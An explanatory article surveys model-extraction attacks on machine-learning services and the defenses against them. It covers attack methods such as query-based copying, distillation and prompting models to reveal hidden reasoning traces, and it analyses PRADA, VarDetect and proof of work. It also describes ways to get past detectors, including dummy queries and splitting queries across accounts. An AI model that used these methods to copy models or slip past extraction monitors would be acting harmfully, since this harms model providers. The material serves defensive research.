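# Defenses against model extraction: passive, active, reactive and proactive methods, and what they do to accuracy and state

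## How a model is copied through its interface

Model extraction, or model stealing, is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can only send it questions and read its answers. The attacker uses the answers from this model, called the victim model, to train a second model, called the copy, until the two behave alike. The attacker never sees the victim's parameters (the numbers set during training) or its training data. These are expensive to produce, and an attacker with a good enough copy doesn't need them.

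*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) sorts defenses into four classes and scores them on whether the service must keep records about its users and whether honest users still get accurate answers. Whether those scores are right depends a good deal on how the attack works and what the attacker starts with.

### What a prediction service returns

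Most commercial models are offered through a prediction service. A customer sends an input over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and return the output, usually for a fee per query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the common name for this arrangement, machine learning as a service.

The output can be more or less detailed. Take a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It first computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, and then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

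$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a photograph gets logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, the probability vector is roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. The service might return the logits, all three probabilities, or only the top label, "cat". *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) also lists two levels in between: the top label with its probability, and the few highest classes with theirs. The label alone hides that dog came second, and such details are useful for training a copy. Many language model services return only text.

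For simple models, probabilities can be enough to solve for the parameters outright. Logistic regression, a basic two-class classifier, takes an input $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$, where the $d$ weights in $w$ and the constant $\beta$ are the secret. Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta,$$

so every query yields one linear equation, and $d+1$ random queries will almost always determine all $d+1$ unknowns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this to a digit classifier that they had set up on Amazon's service. It took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. When they assumed a service that returned labels only, they could still match several types of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but for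 some they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Attackers cannot copy large neural networks with algebra like this. Jagielski and colleagues proved that copying some networks exactly takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width. Their method for recovering weights worked only on two-layer networks, and only when the service returned logits at very high precision. For any larger network, attackers have to train the copy.

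### The extraction loop

Training a copy takes three steps, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, set out for language models but which apply to classifiers as well. The attacker chooses queries $x_1, \dots, x_N$, collects the victim's answers $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_N)$, and then looks for the model $\hat f$ whose own answers differ least from them:

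$$\hat f = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(g(x_i), f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $g$ is any model the attacker could train, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a number that grows as two answers differ more. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the victim model supplies the labels instead of people.

Copying becomes a loop when the attacker uses the half-trained copy to choose the next queries. The usual technique is active learning, in which the attacker queries the inputs on which the copy is least certain. The gain depends on the number of queries. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) found that active learning raised one copy's accuracy from 73.7% to 78.5% at 10,000 queries. At 1,000 or 5,000 queries it sometimes made copies worse, probably because they were still too poor to be useful for choosing queries.

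### Accuracy and fidelity

Success can mean two things. Task accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is how often it gives the victim's answer, right or wrong. On a test set of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big],$$

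where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the victim model classifies eight of ten test images correctly. A copy that classifies all ten correctly has 100% accuracy but 80% fidelity, because its answers differ from the victim's on the two images the victim got wrong. A copy that gives the same answer as the victim on every image has 100% fidelity and 80% accuracy.

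The gap also appears in practice. Oliynyk and colleagues attacked one victim model that classified 93.6% of test images correctly. Their best copy reached 96.7% accuracy and 93.5% fidelity. It reproduced 98% of the victim's correct answers but only 21% of its errors. The copy had an advantage because its training started from a network pretrained on a large general image collection, while the victim was trained from scratch. Errors are hard to copy because they follow no pattern that the copy could learn from the rest of the data.

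Which measure matters depends on the attacker's motive. Someone who wants to sell a rival service or stop paying for queries needs accuracy, while a spammer trying to get past a filter needs fidelity, because a message that fools the copy is useful only if it also fools the original. The spammer cares about agreement on unusual inputs, where it is hardest to get. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a clothing classifier under the same conditions as the victim, including the same random seeds. The copies agreed with the victim on 93.7% of ordinary test images but on 65.7% of random noise inputs.

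Language models rarely have a single right output to compare, so researchers measure fidelity by text similarity. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, ran six attacks on one 70-billion-parameter model with 1,000 queries each. One attack, Model Leeching, which keeps only the parsed answer from each response, produced a copy with 61.1% average accuracy across six benchmarks and a text similarity of 0.07. Another, QEDKS, which trains on complete responses, produced a copy with 59.1% accuracy and a similarity of 0.35. A defense can therefore look strong on one measure and weak on the other. The accuracy figures also somewhat overstate what the attacks achieved, since every copy started as a competent 8-billion-parameter model and owed part of its score to that.

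### What the attacker has to begin with

For image classifiers, the number of queries depends mostly on the images the attacker already has. The table gives query counts from Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) for three standard benchmarks: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The last column shows the accuracy of their copies on CIFAR-10, where the victim model scored 95.6%.

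| Attack | Attacker's data | Queries | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | Unlabeled images from the victim's own domain | Under 10,000 | 91.7% after 8,000 |
| Knockoff Nets | Natural images from elsewhere | 1,000–30,000 (MNIST); 1,000–50,000 (SVHN, CIFAR-10) | 87.8% after 30,000 |
| CopyCat CNN | Natural images from elsewhere | 1,000–50,000 | 78.1% after 30,000 |
| Jacobian | A small in-domain seed set, enlarged artificially | 10,000–80,000 (MNIST); 10,000–150,000 (SVHN, CIFAR-10) | 30.5% after 9,000 |
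| DataFree | Synthetic images only | 2 million (MNIST, SVHN); 20 million (CIFAR-10) | 87.2% after 20 million |

MixMatch needs so few queries because most of its training images are never sent to the victim. The attacker queries the victim for labels on some images and uses the copy's own predictions as labels for the rest, averaging them over flipped and cropped versions of each image. MixMatch also blends pairs of images together. In the original experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, 250 queries produced a CIFAR-10 copy with 88.0% accuracy, while ordinary training on 4,000 answers produced one with 86.5%. Their attacker had the victim's entire training set without the labels, which few real attackers will have.

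Knockoff Nets and CopyCat query the victim with whatever natural images are available. These inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning that they do not resemble the victim's training data. Knockoff Nets trains on the scores for all classes and CopyCat on labels alone, which probably accounts for much of the difference between them. For the CIFAR-10 result, though, the queries were somewhat similar to the training data because they came from CIFAR-100, a related collection of photographs in the same format but with other categories.

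The Jacobian attack starts from a small set of real images, 150 in these tests. In each round, the attacker computes how the copy's score for the victim's label would change with each pixel, shifts each image a small step in that direction, and queries the victim with the shifted images. Adding them doubles the set each round, and they show where the victim's answers change. The method aims for fidelity, so that the attacker can later use the copy to fool the victim. Its poor accuracy in the table therefore matters less than it would for an attack aimed at accuracy.

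DataFree starts without any images. A second network, the generator, produces images on which the copy's and the victim's outputs differ, and the copy is trained to reduce that difference. To improve the generator, the attacker must know how the victim's output responds to small changes in an image. Without access to the victim's parameters, the attacker can learn this only by querying the victim with many slightly altered images, which brings the total number of queries into the millions.

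That last row is out of date. Oliynyk and colleagues made their queries with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and reached 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries, seeing only labels. DataFree reached 87.2%, but it used 2,000 times as many queries and saw full scores. *DiMEx* (2026), which also uses a diffusion model, assumes a budget typically below 100,000 queries. Such attackers are "data-free" only in that they rely on a generator trained on pictures somebody else collected. Still, a defender can no longer assume that an attacker without data must send millions of queries, or queries that look like noise.

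In experiments from 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues simulated an honest customer by sending the victim model random in-distribution images, which resemble its training data. On SVHN, 24,000 of these images were enough to train a copy with 95.6% accuracy, against the victim's 96.2%. A customer who sends enough ordinary queries therefore has what they need to train a copy, and the provider can't tell from the individual queries whether they will.

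### Distillation and reasoning traces

For language models, extraction usually takes the form of distillation, or training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes this authorized use from adversarial distillation, where the student's developer has no permission and often breaks the provider's terms of use. The main concern in the brief is safety, because the student may acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

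An attacker copying a language model mainly wants its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before its final answer. The final answer to a math problem doesn't show the student model how to reach it. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured the difference on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A student trained only on questions and answers solved 3.4% of them. When trained on reasoning text from frontier models, it solved 52% to 55%.

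The effect is sometimes smaller. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that a student succeeded on 41.5% of website tasks after training with full traces and on 33.6% after training without any. The gap is presumably small because the recorded clicks and keystrokes already show much of the method. Training with traces cut off at 500 characters was worse than training with none, with a success rate of 31.0%. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that even a complete, detailed derivation may come in a form that the student struggles to learn.

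Many providers now hide the full reasoning trace or show only a summary. According to the Frontier Model Forum, attackers try to extract it anyway by prompting the model to spell out its reasoning, asking it to criticize and improve a chain of reasoning they supply, or having it grade another model's work and explain the grade in full. Legitimate users make all of these requests too.

### Where a defender can act

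A provider controls the service but not what an attacker does with its answers. The attacker can discard the less useful ones, give the best ones more weight, or paraphrase them all before training. This leaves four points at which a defense can act.

The provider's first chance to defend the model comes when queries arrive. It can look for patterns that suggest extraction, using only the inputs and the accounts that sent them. As the model forms its answer, the provider can make the answer less informative or deliberately misleading, at some risk to honest customers. Once the answer is ready, the provider can withhold it until the user has done some computation, as Dziedzic and colleagues proposed. The last chance comes after a copy has appeared, when the owner can test a suspect model for signs of its origin. This test requires some access to the suspect model, which a thief can avoid giving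 by keeping the copy private.

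## The four classes of defense, and what "accuracy" and "state" mean

Dziedzic and colleagues have a class of defense for each of these four points. Passive defenses watch the queries as they arrive, active defenses change the answers, proactive defenses make the answers costly to obtain, and reactive defenses help an owner prove that a suspect model is a copy. At the back of their paper they scored eight defenses on two properties:

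| Defense | Class | Accuracy | State | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Passive | Preserved | Stateful | Checks how a user's queries are distributed |
| VarDetect | Passive | Preserved | Stateful | Checks how a user's queries are distributed |
| Prediction poisoning | Active | Bounded | Stateless | Alters the answers |
| Adaptive misinformation | Active | Bounded | Stateless | Alters the answers |
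| Watermarking | Reactive | Not applicable | Not applicable | Plants a secret in the model |
| Dataset inference | Reactive | Not applicable | Not applicable | Settles who owns a model |
| Proof of learning | Reactive | Not applicable | Not applicable | Uses records of the training |
| Proof of work | Proactive | Preserved | Stateful | Sets puzzles that get harder as queries reveal more |

With a stateful defense, the provider records a user's queries, and that record affects how it treats the user later, while with a stateless defense it handles each query separately. Accuracy is preserved if honest users get exactly the model's own answers, and bounded if the answers they get differ from the model's own by no more than a set amount.

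PRADA and VarDetect raise an alarm when a user's queries follow an unusual pattern. Prediction poisoning distorts the probabilities to disrupt the copy's training, while adaptive misinformation gives wrong answers to queries that look out-of-distribution. A watermark is a secret pattern that a copy should inherit. Dataset inference tests a suspect model for signs of the owner's private training data, and proof of learning relies on a log of the original training. Under proof of work, users must solve a puzzle before they can read an answer.

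Proof of work, the authors' own method, looks strong in the table because it is the only entry that hinders theft without changing the answers. PRADA and VarDetect also leave the answers unchanged, but they only raise an alarm, which does not stop theft by itself. The table has a single pair of scores for each class, which suggests that the class determines the scores, but this pattern depends a good deal on the choice of examples.

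### When a defense acts, what it changes and who pays

A passive defense runs while queries come in and does not change the answers. It uses the provider's computing time and usually some storage. It harms honest users only if the provider mistakes them for attackers.

An active defense changes the model's answers as it gives them, so honest users get worse ones. It may also add work for the provider. In prediction poisoning, for example, the provider must calculate how each answer would affect the copy's training, which takes a lot of computation.

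A proactive defense acts before the user reads the answer, and it changes only the work needed to get that answer. In experiments by Dziedzic and colleagues, proof of work added 3% to 23% to an honest user's total time, while attackers who queried with natural images from other sources needed 40 to 290 times as long. The defense also adds work for the provider. Labeling 64 house-number images took 0.25 seconds without estimating how much the answers revealed, and 2.17 seconds with the estimate.

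A reactive defense is useful only after the theft, so the owner still bears the loss. It should not reduce accuracy for honest users, which is presumably why the table has "not applicable" under accuracy, but watermarking can reduce it. The same paper's appendix says that entangled watermarks, which a model learns together with its ordinary task, lower accuracy somewhat. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) describes another kind of watermark, for which the provider changes the output probabilities on a small share of customers' queries, such as 0.5% or less.

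Liu and colleagues, who sort defenses by the stage of the attack, place watermarks of this kind at two stages, because the provider alters the responses during querying and tests the copy after training. They distinguish these watermarks from active defenses, which also alter responses but do so to make the copy worse. A watermark is meant to make the copy recognizable, even if the copy is very good.

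### Where the 2022 classification wavers

Truncation means returning less of the output, for example only the top-1 label (the class the model ranks highest) instead of all the probabilities. Dziedzic and colleagues class truncation as a passive defense, along with detection. They write in their introduction that both methods lower the quality of results for legitimate users, but their table lists accuracy as "preserved" for both of its passive defenses, PRADA and VarDetect. Those entries are defensible, because neither defense truncates the output. The table has no row for truncation, which would be listed as stateless and not preserving accuracy, the opposite of PRADA and VarDetect on both counts.

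The group changed its classification within the year. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) list truncation as active and reserve "passive" for detection. In undated slides on proof of work, Dziedzic and colleagues use only two classes, active and reactive, and put PRADA under active alongside prediction poisoning and adaptive misinformation.

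The original paper presents proof of work as a new, proactive class of defense and, in the same paragraph, as the first active defense that leaves accuracy entirely intact. Its ethics statement also calls proof of work active. The paper defines active defenses as those that change the answers, and by that definition proof of work isn't active. The label fits if "active" means interfering with a theft in progress, but then the claim to be first needs checking against earlier active defenses. One of these, by Lee and colleagues in 2019, never changed the top-1 label, and the proof-of-work paper's appendix describes it as "accuracy-preserving", so whether proof of work came first depends on what accuracy means.

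### How other researchers use the same words

PRADA alone has had four labels. The proof-of-work paper and *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) call it passive. The slides and *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) call it active, while Khaled and colleagues call it reactive. Zhao and colleagues, in their systematic survey of August 2025, use none of these terms and classify it as attack detection.

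Much of the trouble comes from two meanings of "passive". Dziedzic and colleagues, in their paper on self-supervised models, use it only for defenses that try to detect an attack. Others use it for any defense that does not prevent the theft, which includes watermarking. Chen and colleagues use this second meaning, as does the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). So does *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026), which is about models that process networks of connected items.

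"Reactive" can describe defenses used after a theft, or those that respond to any attack, including one still under way. In the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), it covers both monitors and tests of ownership. "Proactive" often just means preventive. Oliynyk and colleagues apply it to training the victim model from scratch instead of building on a pretrained network, but this precaution did not protect the models they attacked.

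The table shows what each source calls the main kinds of defense. A dash means that the source does not class proof of work.

| Source | Watching queries | Altering answers | Watermarks and other proofs of ownership | Proof of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziedzic and colleagues, proof-of-work paper | Passive | Active | Reactive | Proactive, sometimes active |
| Dziedzic and colleagues, self-supervised models | Passive | Active | Reactive | Proactive |
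| Dziedzic and colleagues, slides | Active | Active | Reactive | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Active | Active | Passive | Active |
| Khaled and colleagues | Reactive | Proactive | Separate group | – |
| *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* | Reactive | Proactive | Reactive | – |
| Oliynyk and colleagues | Reactive | Proactive | Reactive | – |
| Yao and colleagues | Real-time, passive | Real-time, active | Post-stealing | Real-time, active |
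| Wen and colleagues | Passive | Active | Passive | – |
| *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* | Passive | Active | Passive | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Detection | Prevention | Ownership verification | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Query detection | Response modification | Post-training verification | – |

Yao and colleagues list a 2022 active defense by "Adam et al.", which is almost certainly the proof-of-work paper, cited by Adam Dziedzic's first name. They also cite Tribhuvanesh Orekondy, the lead author of the prediction poisoning paper, by his first name.

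Sorting by stage or by goal avoids the disputed adjectives, but some defenses still don't fit. Zhao and colleagues add a category, integrated frameworks, for defenses that combine several methods. They also place QUEEN under monitoring, although its purpose is to alter answers once monitoring finds a risk.

From here on, a defense is passive if the provider monitors queries without changing the answers. It is active if the answers change in any way, including truncation, which removes information for honest users as well as attackers. It is proactive if the answers stay intact but are harder to obtain. It is reactive if its purpose is to prove a theft afterwards, even if the provider had to alter some answers to create the evidence. Adaptive misinformation combines a detector with false answers and counts as active, because some honest users will receive those answers. Wen and colleagues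 treat a cap on the number of queries as active, but it is closer to a proactive defense under these definitions, since the answers customers do get are exact.

### Four meanings of accuracy

The plainest meaning is the model's own test score. This is the figure to check when a defense changes the model itself. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, for example, replace the victim model with a group of substitutes, which they train to imitate it on ordinary inputs while being hard to copy. They measure what honest users lose by comparing the substitute's outputs with the original's:

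$$U(f_1, f_2) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_1(x), f_2(x))\big]$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two models, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $K$ is its upper limit, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. The result is 1 when the outputs match on every input.

Agreement and test score can differ, just as fidelity and accuracy can for a copy. Suppose the original classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and the substitute labels three of the 100 differently. It corrects one error, gets one image wrong that the original got right, and replaces one wrong label with another, so its test score is still 90%. If the loss is 1 for a changed label and 0 otherwise, its agreement with the original is 0.97. A customer who has built a product around the original's behavior may notice all three changes.

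Accuracy can also refer to the label the service releases. In their appendix, Dziedzic and colleagues divide active defenses into accuracy-preserving ones, which never change the top-1 label, and accuracy-constrained ones, which may change it as long as the overall drop in accuracy stays within a limit. Oliynyk and colleagues tested defenses that change very few labels, so protected and unprotected models gave identical outputs on about 99% of the data. These defenses did little harm to honest users, but in most cases they also made the attackers' copies no more than 1% worse.

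A limit on the overall drop in accuracy does little to limit the error in any one answer. A service allowed to lose one percentage point of accuracy can still give a completely wrong label to one customer in a hundred, possibly the same customer every time. Adaptive misinformation carries this risk for honest users whose inputs are unusual. A limit on how much each answer may change would protect them better, so "bounded" can refer to different standards.

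Many customers use the probabilities as well as the label. Chen and colleagues assume that users care about the whole probability vector, which they might use to recognize inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a defense changes the photograph's probabilities from 67% cat, 24% dog and 9% fox to 40%, 35% and 25%, the label is still "cat" and the test score does not change. But a customer who sends every image below 60% confidence to a human reviewer will now send this one.

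Some models return no label for a defense to preserve. Self-supervised models, which learn from unlabeled data, return a long list of numbers describing the input (2,048 of them for one popular image model). Customers use these numbers to train their own classifiers, so the only sensible test of a defense is how well those classifiers work. When Dziedzic and colleagues added random noise to the numbers, performance fell by about 1% to 2% for honest customers and by up to 10% for a stolen copy, provided the attacker did nothing to counter the noise. Language models also lack a single label to preserve, because customers want the text itself. Rewriting a response may keep a math answer correct but remove an explanation the customer wanted.

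The last meaning of "accuracy" is whether an honest user gets an answer at all. PRADA and VarDetect count as "preserved" because watching queries doesn't alter answers, but the provider presumably plans to act on an alarm. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* describes a monitor as a possible trigger for a second, preventive defense. If the provider responds by distorting the suspect's answers, the combination is an active defense and its accuracy is bounded at best. If the provider blocks the account instead, every answer it releases is still exact, but a wrongly accused customer gets none. Yao and colleagues warn that Extraction Monitor, an early detector, may raise many false alarms about honest clients.

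Proof of work raises a milder version of the problem. Everyone who solves the puzzle gets the model's own answer, but customers with slow computers wait longer for it, as Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge. The word "preserved" is fair for the answer customers eventually read, but it doesn't cover the wait.

The defense by Lee and colleagues distorts the probabilities but leaves the top-1 label unchanged, so that an attacker has only the labels to work with. If a service returns only labels, customers get the model's own answers, but the defense has no probabilities to distort. If the service returns probabilities, the defense works and customers get altered answers. On the definition used here, its accuracy is therefore bounded at best, and only if the distortion has a limit. This does not contradict the claim that proof of work was the first defense of its kind to leave accuracy intact,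 as long as accuracy means the full answer.

### Records about users and secrets of the owner

Stateful defenses vary widely in how much they store. For proof of work, Dziedzic and colleagues keep one number per user, a running total of how much that user's queries have revealed. For self-supervised models, Dziedzic and colleagues consider keeping a history of each user's outputs, so that the provider can check whether a new query is an altered version of an earlier image. They compare compressed outputs instead of images because the outputs take much less space to store.

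Some defenses require the defender to keep information other than customers' queries. The owner of a watermarked model keeps the secret pattern, dataset inference requires the private training data, and proof of learning requires the training log. One active defense, by Kariyappa and colleagues in 2021, uses a secret hash function, a fixed rule that chooses which of several models answers each query. The provider has to protect the rule, but the defense is stateless because a customer's earlier queries don't affect the next answer.

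The distinction also applies to what detectors store. According to Yao and colleagues, existing detectors have to maintain past queries, training points or local proxy models, which stand in for the copy a client might be training. Past queries are state. A proxy model is also state if the provider trains it on one client's queries, because it is a condensed record of them. Training points are not state, because they belong to the owner and would be the same if the service had no customers.

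Adaptive misinformation includes a detector but is stateless, because it judges each query without reference to earlier ones. Dziedzic and colleagues list it as stateless in their table, although they write that detection makes a defense stateful. Active defenses can be stateful or stateless. Wen and colleagues contrast two for graph models: ADAGE, which tracks how varied the queries are across sessions and blocks suspicious requests, and their own GraphRP, which uses only the structure of the current input to decide how much to distort an answer. The table's "stateful" entry for proof of work applies only to the version that its authors tested. They also suggested setting the work for each query separately, with no running total, but left that for future work.

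QUEEN is harder to classify because it is an active defense that also keeps state. For each class of image, the provider keeps a running total of how much of the model's most informative region the queries have covered. The provider blurs the probabilities while the total is below a threshold, then switches to probabilities designed to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. The same photograph can therefore get different answers depending on earlier queries, which makes QUEEN stateful whether the provider keeps one total per customer or a single total for everyone. With a shared total, though, the record would not identify any particular user, and one customer's heavy use could make another customer's answers worse.

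## Passive defenses: detecting extraction from the pattern of queries

A single query rarely identifies an attacker. A photograph of a cat could come from a paying customer or from someone training a copy, and honest customers sometimes send odd inputs. Most detectors for image classifiers still judge each query separately, but some examine many queries from one account together. PRADA compares an account's queries with each other, while two later detectors, VarDetect and FDINet, compare them with the victim's training data. Which attackers a detector catches depends largely on which comparison it makes.

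### PRADA: distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) uses the distances between queries to detect extraction. The distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Images are points in a bounded space because every pixel value lies within a fixed range. Juuti and colleagues therefore expected the distances between an honest customer's queries to come close to a bell curve. They expected an attacker's not to, because attackers who make new queries by altering old ones control the distance between them.

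The Jacobian attack, for example, moves every pixel of an image up or down by the same small step. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 to 1 and a step of 0.1, the altered image is at a distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from the original, unless some pixels are too close to the edge of the range to move the full step. Hundreds of altered images produce a spike at 2.8 in the distribution of distances.

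PRADA handles each account's queries as follows:

1. The victim model assigns the new query $x$ to a class $c$.
2. PRADA finds the distance from $x$ to the nearest stored query of that class, $d_{\min}(x) = \min_{y \in G_c} \lVert x - y \rVert$, where $G_c$ is the stored set, and adds this distance to a list $D$.
3. If the distance is above a cutoff for that class, PRADA stores $x$ as well. The cutoff is the mean of the distances recorded for stored queries minus one standard deviation, and it never goes down. Near-duplicates therefore stay out of the stored set.
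4. Once $D$ holds more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest look normally distributed.

The test in the last step is the Shapiro–Wilk test. It sorts the $n$ distances from smallest, $d_{(1)}$, to largest, $d_{(n)}$, and computes

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar d)^2},$$

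where $\bar d$ is the mean and the constants $a_i$ come from the positions that sorted values would be expected to take in a normal sample. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve and lower when they don't. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold $\delta$ set by the provider. A higher threshold catches more attacks and causes more false alarms.

The geometric fact concerns distances between random pairs of points, but PRADA measures the distance from each new query to the nearest stored one. The reasons to expect a bell curve are therefore mostly empirical.

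Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on classifiers of handwritten digits and German traffic signs. Of the four attacks they ran, the Tramèr attack sends random noise and then searches between earlier inputs for points where the copy's answer changes. T-RND, their own improvement on the Jacobian attack, pushes images toward randomly chosen classes, and Color randomly shifts the colors of whole images. To measure false alarms, they simulated honest customers who each sent 6,000 images, split the images into chunks of 50, and counted the chunks with at least one alarm.

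| Victim model and threshold | Chunks with false alarms | Tramèr: queries before alarm | Jacobian | T-RND | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | Not run |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | Not run |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, without road sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

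Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real images to altered ones. The false-alarm rates of zero are weaker evidence, because they were measured on the same honest traffic used to choose thresholds that raised no alarms. For the digit model, that traffic was 1,800 chunks from 15 simulated customers. Even on fresh data, no alarms in 1,800 independent chunks would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 0.2%.

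The last row leaves out self-driving cars, the honest customers that are hardest for the detector to handle. As a car approaches a road sign, it sends a series of similar pictures, and the distances between them don't form a bell curve. At a threshold of 0.94, these sequences caused many false alarms. A provider with such customers would have to lower the threshold, and would then miss T-RND, because its larger steps happen to produce distances like those between real traffic-sign images.

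An attacker detected early still keeps what it has already extracted. On the digit model, the T-RND attacker's copy had an agreement score of 82.9% with the victim after just 100 real images, before the attacker sent any altered ones. After 102,400 queries the score was 97.9%, so an alarm at query 130 would deny that attacker only the last 15 points. On traffic signs the starting score was 32.0%, so an early alarm would protect more of the model.

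Attackers who know how PRADA works can hide useful queries among dummy ones that restore the bell curve. The PRADA paper estimates that this takes 3 to 10 times as many dummies as there were queries in the original attack. For example, a Jacobian attack of 1,600 queries on the digit model needed 14,274 dummies. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that the attacker can produce an image at any desired distance. In the paper's test, dummies made by adding noise to real images formed a second peak. Splitting the queries among several accounts is much easier, since PRADA examines each account separately.

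### Why natural images get past PRADA

Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA on the assumption that attackers have few natural images and must generate the rest. This was true of the attacks they set out to detect, but Knockoff Nets and CopyCat send ordinary photographs, and the attacker does not control the distances between them. PRADA can therefore fail to distinguish an attacker sending holiday pictures to a traffic-sign classifier from a customer sending traffic signs.

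*D-ADD* (2025) tested PRADA on simulated Knockoff Nets attacks, sending pictures of clothing to a digit classifier and CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It compared the resulting distances with those from honest queries, and PRADA was insensitive to the difference. The paper describes PRADA as unsuitable for this kind of attack and for data-free attacks that use a generator.

The same blind spot appears in the original experiments. One group of simulated honest customers sent images of random pixels, which produced a near-perfect bell curve. The Tramèr attack also begins with random noise, so PRADA did not detect it for over 5,000 queries, until the attacker began searching between earlier points.

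Juuti and colleagues deliberately designed their detector to ignore the training data. This creates the blind spot, but it also avoids false alarms on customers whose images differ from that data, such as those sending Belgian road signs to a model trained on German ones. A detector that uses the training data can catch the holiday pictures, but its designer has to decide how much an honest customer's images may differ from that data.

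### VarDetect and FDINet: comparing queries with the training data

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents VarDetect, which makes that comparison in a learned space. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (32 here) and then reconstructs the image from them. VarDetect's autoencoder arranges images around two centers, one for the victim's training images and one for outliers, whereas an ordinary variational autoencoder arranges its training images around a single center.

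The outliers are training images blended with random noise:

$$x_{\text{out}} = \tau x + (1-\tau)\, n,$$

where $x$ is a training image, $n$ is noise and $\tau$ sets the mix. Training pulls the codes of real images toward 0 in every coordinate and those of outliers toward 5. The provider therefore needs no examples of real attacks. According to Pal and colleagues, an earlier detector by Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, could also stop attackers with natural images, but it assumed access to the attacker's dataset.

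In use, VarDetect keeps each account's last 100 queries, encodes them and measures how far they are, as a group, from the encoded training images. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Given two sets of codes $A$ and $B$ and a similarity function $K$, its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{K}(A,A) + \overline{K}(B,B) - 2\,\overline{K}(A,B),$$

where $\overline{K}(A,B)$ is the average similarity between members of $A$ and members of $B$. If the two sets have the same distribution, the three terms nearly cancel and the MMD is close to zero. If each set is tightly clustered and far from the other, the last term almost vanishes and the MMD is large. For similarity, Pal and colleagues use

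$$K(z, z') = \sum_{\sigma} e^{-\lVert z - z' \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2},$$

with five widths $\sigma$ from 1 to 20, so that the measure picks up both small and large differences. VarDetect raises an alarm when the MMD passes a threshold.

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on classifiers of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. They simulated two types of honest customer: one sent ordinary test images, and the other sent similar images from classes the model had never seen. The main attackers sent random noise, slightly altered real images, or general photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. A threshold of 0.25 was enough to admit the first type of customer, and at 0.5 VarDetect admitted both types and caught all three attackers. Noise was the easiest to catch and natural photographs the hardest. Pal and colleagues also report that VarDetect detected attackers who knew about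 it and adapted, and that the copies made under its protection performed poorly.

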